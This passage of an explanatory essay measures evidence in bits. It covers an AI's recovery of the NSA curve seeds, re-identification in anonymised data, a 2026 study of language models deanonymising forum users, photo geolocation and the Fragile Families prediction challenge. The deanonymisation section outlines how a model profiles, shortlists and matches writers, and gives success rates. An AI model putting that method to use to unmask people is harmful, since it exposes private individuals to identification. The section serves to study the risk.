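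2³⁹ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹²¹

or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁶ for each seed.

Claude could have tried other generators and other ways of splitting the output, and each attempt would have been another opportunity for a chance match. But even a trillion attempts would use up only 40 of the 121 bits.

Comparing description lengths leads to the same conclusion. The ten seeds that Valsorda reproduced take up 1,600 bits. Some of them came from the same run of the generator, so specifying all ten takes only six starting times and ten positions, or about 286 bits, plus a few lines of code.

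The search also needed little computing. Generating the first 8,000 candidates for every second of the two years takes about 10¹³ steps of the generator, or about three hours on one processor at a billion steps a second. Anyone who had thought of lrand48, the clock and the eight-digit pieces could have found the seeds this way, without clever mathematics.

They might still have given up too soon. In 2023, Valsorda estimated a 99% chance that the P-256 seed was among the first 1,175 candidates, and a 99% chance that the seed for P-521, the largest curve, was among the first 2,400. Searches that stopped at these limits would have found the P-192 and P-521 seeds but missed the other three.

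The difficult part was inventing the right hypothesis; people had spent years checking the wrong ones. Cook may be right that the search needed a lot of brute force, and that even coming up with possibilities to check was a sort of brute force at a higher level. Once Claude had the right hypothesis, the 160 matching digits were enough to rank it first and rely on it.

### Why it was possible

If the engineers had chosen the seeds by rolling dice, no method could have recovered anything about how they did it. If they had used a strong cryptographic generator, finding its key could have been as hopeless as breaking AES. But they used lrand48, which is fine for simulations but was never meant for secrets. Its output has patterns that make it easy to reverse.

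Claude also knew a lot about 1990s software. A reasoner that had never heard of lrand48 might conceivably have worked out the generator's rule from the ten seeds, because the rule is short. But it could not have recognised 871,696,354 as a summer night in 1997 without knowing that Unix clocks count seconds from 1970.

Yudkowsky could reasonably cite this case, because the evidence had been public for 25 years and experts who cared about the answer missed it. But the answer completely explained a very small record. Three frames of an apple contain far more digits, and hardly any of them depend on the law of gravity.

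### What the seeds leave unexplained

The program skipped some usable seeds for unknown reasons. In the six runs that Valsorda lists, 21 seeds would have worked, but the NSA's engineers used only ten. He suggests that a bug may have rejected about half of the good ones, or that the testing step may have drawn numbers from the same generator and so passed over some candidates. But the gaps aren't regular, and he found no explanation that fits well.

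In the less popular family, the source of the seed for the curve B-163 is still unknown. The other four seeds in that family give starting times in February 1984, which is too early. Owen reports that Anthropic suggested the program had halved the clock reading, since doubling it gives 17 April 1998. Each curve also has a fixed starting point for calculations, called a base point. Claude traced the base point for P-192 to another piece of 1990s software, but the origins of those for the other four curves in the bounty are still unknown.

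Antipov notes that none of this proves that nobody looked for a hidden weakness. A dishonest designer could have tried many clock readings. But Valsorda calculates that choosing any second in the two years, and any of the first 16 usable seeds, would have given the NSA barely 30 bits of freedom, enough to find a property that about one curve in a billion has. A method that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 for planting a rarer weakness needed 70 bits, so the discovery rules it out.

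A backdoor would therefore require a weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion or so, that the NSA knew about in 1997, and that outside researchers have still not found. That is possible, but very unlikely. The skipped seeds add little to the suspicion, because deliberately choosing the second usable seed for P-256 over the first would have provided only 1 bit of freedom.

### Thirty-three bits

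Identifying one person among the roughly eight billion alive also takes only about 33 bits of information, since log₂(8 billion) ≈ 33.

A few ordinary facts can identify a person, or nearly so. Someone's sex provides about 1 bit of information, and their birthday, without the year, about 8.5. Knowing that they live in a particular town of 80,000 people provides 16.6 more, because only one person in 100,000 lives there. About 110 people in the world fit all three facts, and the year of birth usually reduces them to one or two. The bits add up only if the facts are independent. If you already know that someone lives in Reykjavik, learning that they speak Icelandic provides hardly any information.

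Thirty-three bits of evidence is also too little to be sure who wrote an anonymous letter. If anyone alive could have written it, the prior odds that a particular person did are 1 to eight billion. Thirty-three bits brings those odds to about even, and 99% confidence takes another 6.6 bits.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated from the 1990 census that postal code, sex and full date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got 63%. Even at the lower figure, a hospital can't make most records anonymous by deleting only the names.

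Netflix once published the ratings of nearly half a million subscribers, without names, for a programming competition. Singling out one of them takes about 19 bits of information. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Some subscribers had also rated films under their own names on IMDb, a public website, so it was sometimes possible to link their names to the rest of their Netflix ratings.

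To identify someone whose record is unique in a file, an investigator still needs a second record that connects the same facts to a name, such as an electoral roll or an IMDb page. Without one, even 40 bits about a stranger would single out one person without revealing who it is.

### Language models that identify writers

The older methods needed structured tables of ratings or dates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can work from ordinary writing. Broadly, a model summarises what someone's posts reveal, looks for similar profiles and compares the most promising ones, and it can also decline to answer.

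The researchers used people whose identities were already public rather than trying to unmask anonymous forum users. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then tested whether a model could identify the people again. In other tests, they split one person's posts into two profiles and had a model match the halves. Only in a set of published interviews with scientists did they try to identify people whose names someone else, the publisher, had removed.

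| Test | Possible matches | People correctly identified | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names removed | Anyone on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed about their work | Anyone on the web | 27% (9 of 33) | 82% |
| Profiles on LinkedIn, a careers site, matched to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users, posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
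| Reddit users, film discussions in different groups | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

In the first test, the model named the wrong person for 25 of 338 users and gave no answer for most of the others it missed. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The results for the scientists are less certain, because the researchers had to judge by hand whether each match was right.

An adapted version of the Netflix method, used to match LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, found only 0.1% of people at the same 99% accuracy. Lermen and colleagues don't think the models notice things that a skilled investigator would miss. The main difference is that an investigator might need hours for each person, which used to protect nearly everyone.

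In the film test, the model identified a much larger share of people when it had more films to compare. When 90% of its answers had to be right, it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their posts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Allowing the model to reason for longer made a much smaller difference, raising the share of people it identified from 5.2% to 8.5% at the same accuracy.

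Adding candidates makes the task harder, but only gradually. With 1,000 candidate accounts, the model matched 68.3% of the LinkedIn profiles at 90% accuracy, and with 89,000 it matched 55.2%. The larger pool adds 6.5 bits of uncertainty, so the match rate fell by about two percentage points per extra bit. The researchers extend the trend to 100 million candidates and estimate that the model would still match 27%, though this is well beyond anything they tested.

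Making a short list was easier than naming the person. In the test with the one-year gap, a simple comparison of summaries put the right person among the top 15 of 10,000 candidates about 80% of the time. When the list includes the right person, it eliminates more than nine of the 13 bits of uncertainty. That might be enough for an advertiser, but it shouldn't be enough for the police. The full method could identify only about a third of the people if 99% of its answers had to be right.

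These success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide. Anyone who links a forum account to their LinkedIn page has little reason to be careful about what they post. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for other people.

Even if it is, the share of answers that are right also depends on how many of the people sought can be identified. Suppose only one in ten has left enough traces on the web to be identifiable, and the model succeeds with 67% of those, as in the first test. Suppose it also names a wrong person in 7.4% of all searches, whether or not the right one can be found. Out of 1,000 searches, it would give 67 right names and 74 wrong ones, so more than half of its answers would be wrong, compared with 10% in the test.

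### Where was this photograph taken?

Road markings, plants, soil, buildings and the angle of the sun can reveal where a photograph was taken. In 2023, PIGEON, a program from Stanford University researchers, placed more than 40% of street scenes from around the world within 25 km of the right spot. It also won all six games against one of the best human players of GeoGuessr, an online game based on the same task.

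A circle with a radius of 25 km covers about one part in 76,000 of the Earth's land, so a correct guess at that scale provides about 16 bits. The true figure is somewhat lower because street-camera images are taken along roads. Narrowing the location to a 10-metre plot would take another 24 bits or so. Most scenes probably don't contain that much information without a readable sign or a matching picture. Nearly 60% of PIGEON's guesses were more than 25 km off.

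### When thousands of facts barely help

A detailed record can also be almost useless for a particular question. The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand American children born in large cities around 2000, using repeated interviews and tests. For the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 of the families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

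The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families to learn from, and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. The results, published in 2020, were poor for all 160 teams. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in hardship, and only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by experts did nearly as well.

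If the outcomes follow a bell curve, a prediction that explains a share R² of the variation provides

½ log₂(1 / (1 − R²)) bits

about the outcome. For 20% this is 0.16 bits, and for 5% it is 0.04. The best forecasts of a child's grades had a typical error only about 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for everyone.

As with the equation-finding programs, one team's failure would be weak evidence about the data. But 160 teams used many different methods, and nearly all of them made large errors on the same children. Salganik and his colleagues found that the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method.

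The teams also had only about 2,000 families to learn from, which is very few for 13,000 variables. Someone with records of a million families could detect weaker patterns and would probably predict somewhat better. For a 2024 study, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length. They distinguished between errors caused by too few examples and errors that would remain with unlimited examples of the same kind. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

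The second kind of error arises because much of what decides a 15-year-old's grades happens after the age of nine. A parent may lose a job or a new teacher may take an interest, and small events can have large consequences. The record can indicate how probable such events are, but it can't contain traces of events that haven't happened yet. By contrast, the NSA's seeds were the direct output of the process that Claude was looking for, and an anonymous post comes from the same person as the profile that identifies them.

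Nobody has measured how well a perfect reasoner could predict a child's grades at 15 from the Fragile Families data. One could estimate the limit by comparing the grades of many pairs of children with identical records, but with 13,000 variables no two records are alike. This also makes the children easy to identify, even though the data could barely predict how they would do at school. Picking out one of the 4,242 families takes only about 12 bits, so a neighbour who knew a few details might recognise a child. The organisers reviewed this risk and added safeguards before the challenge.
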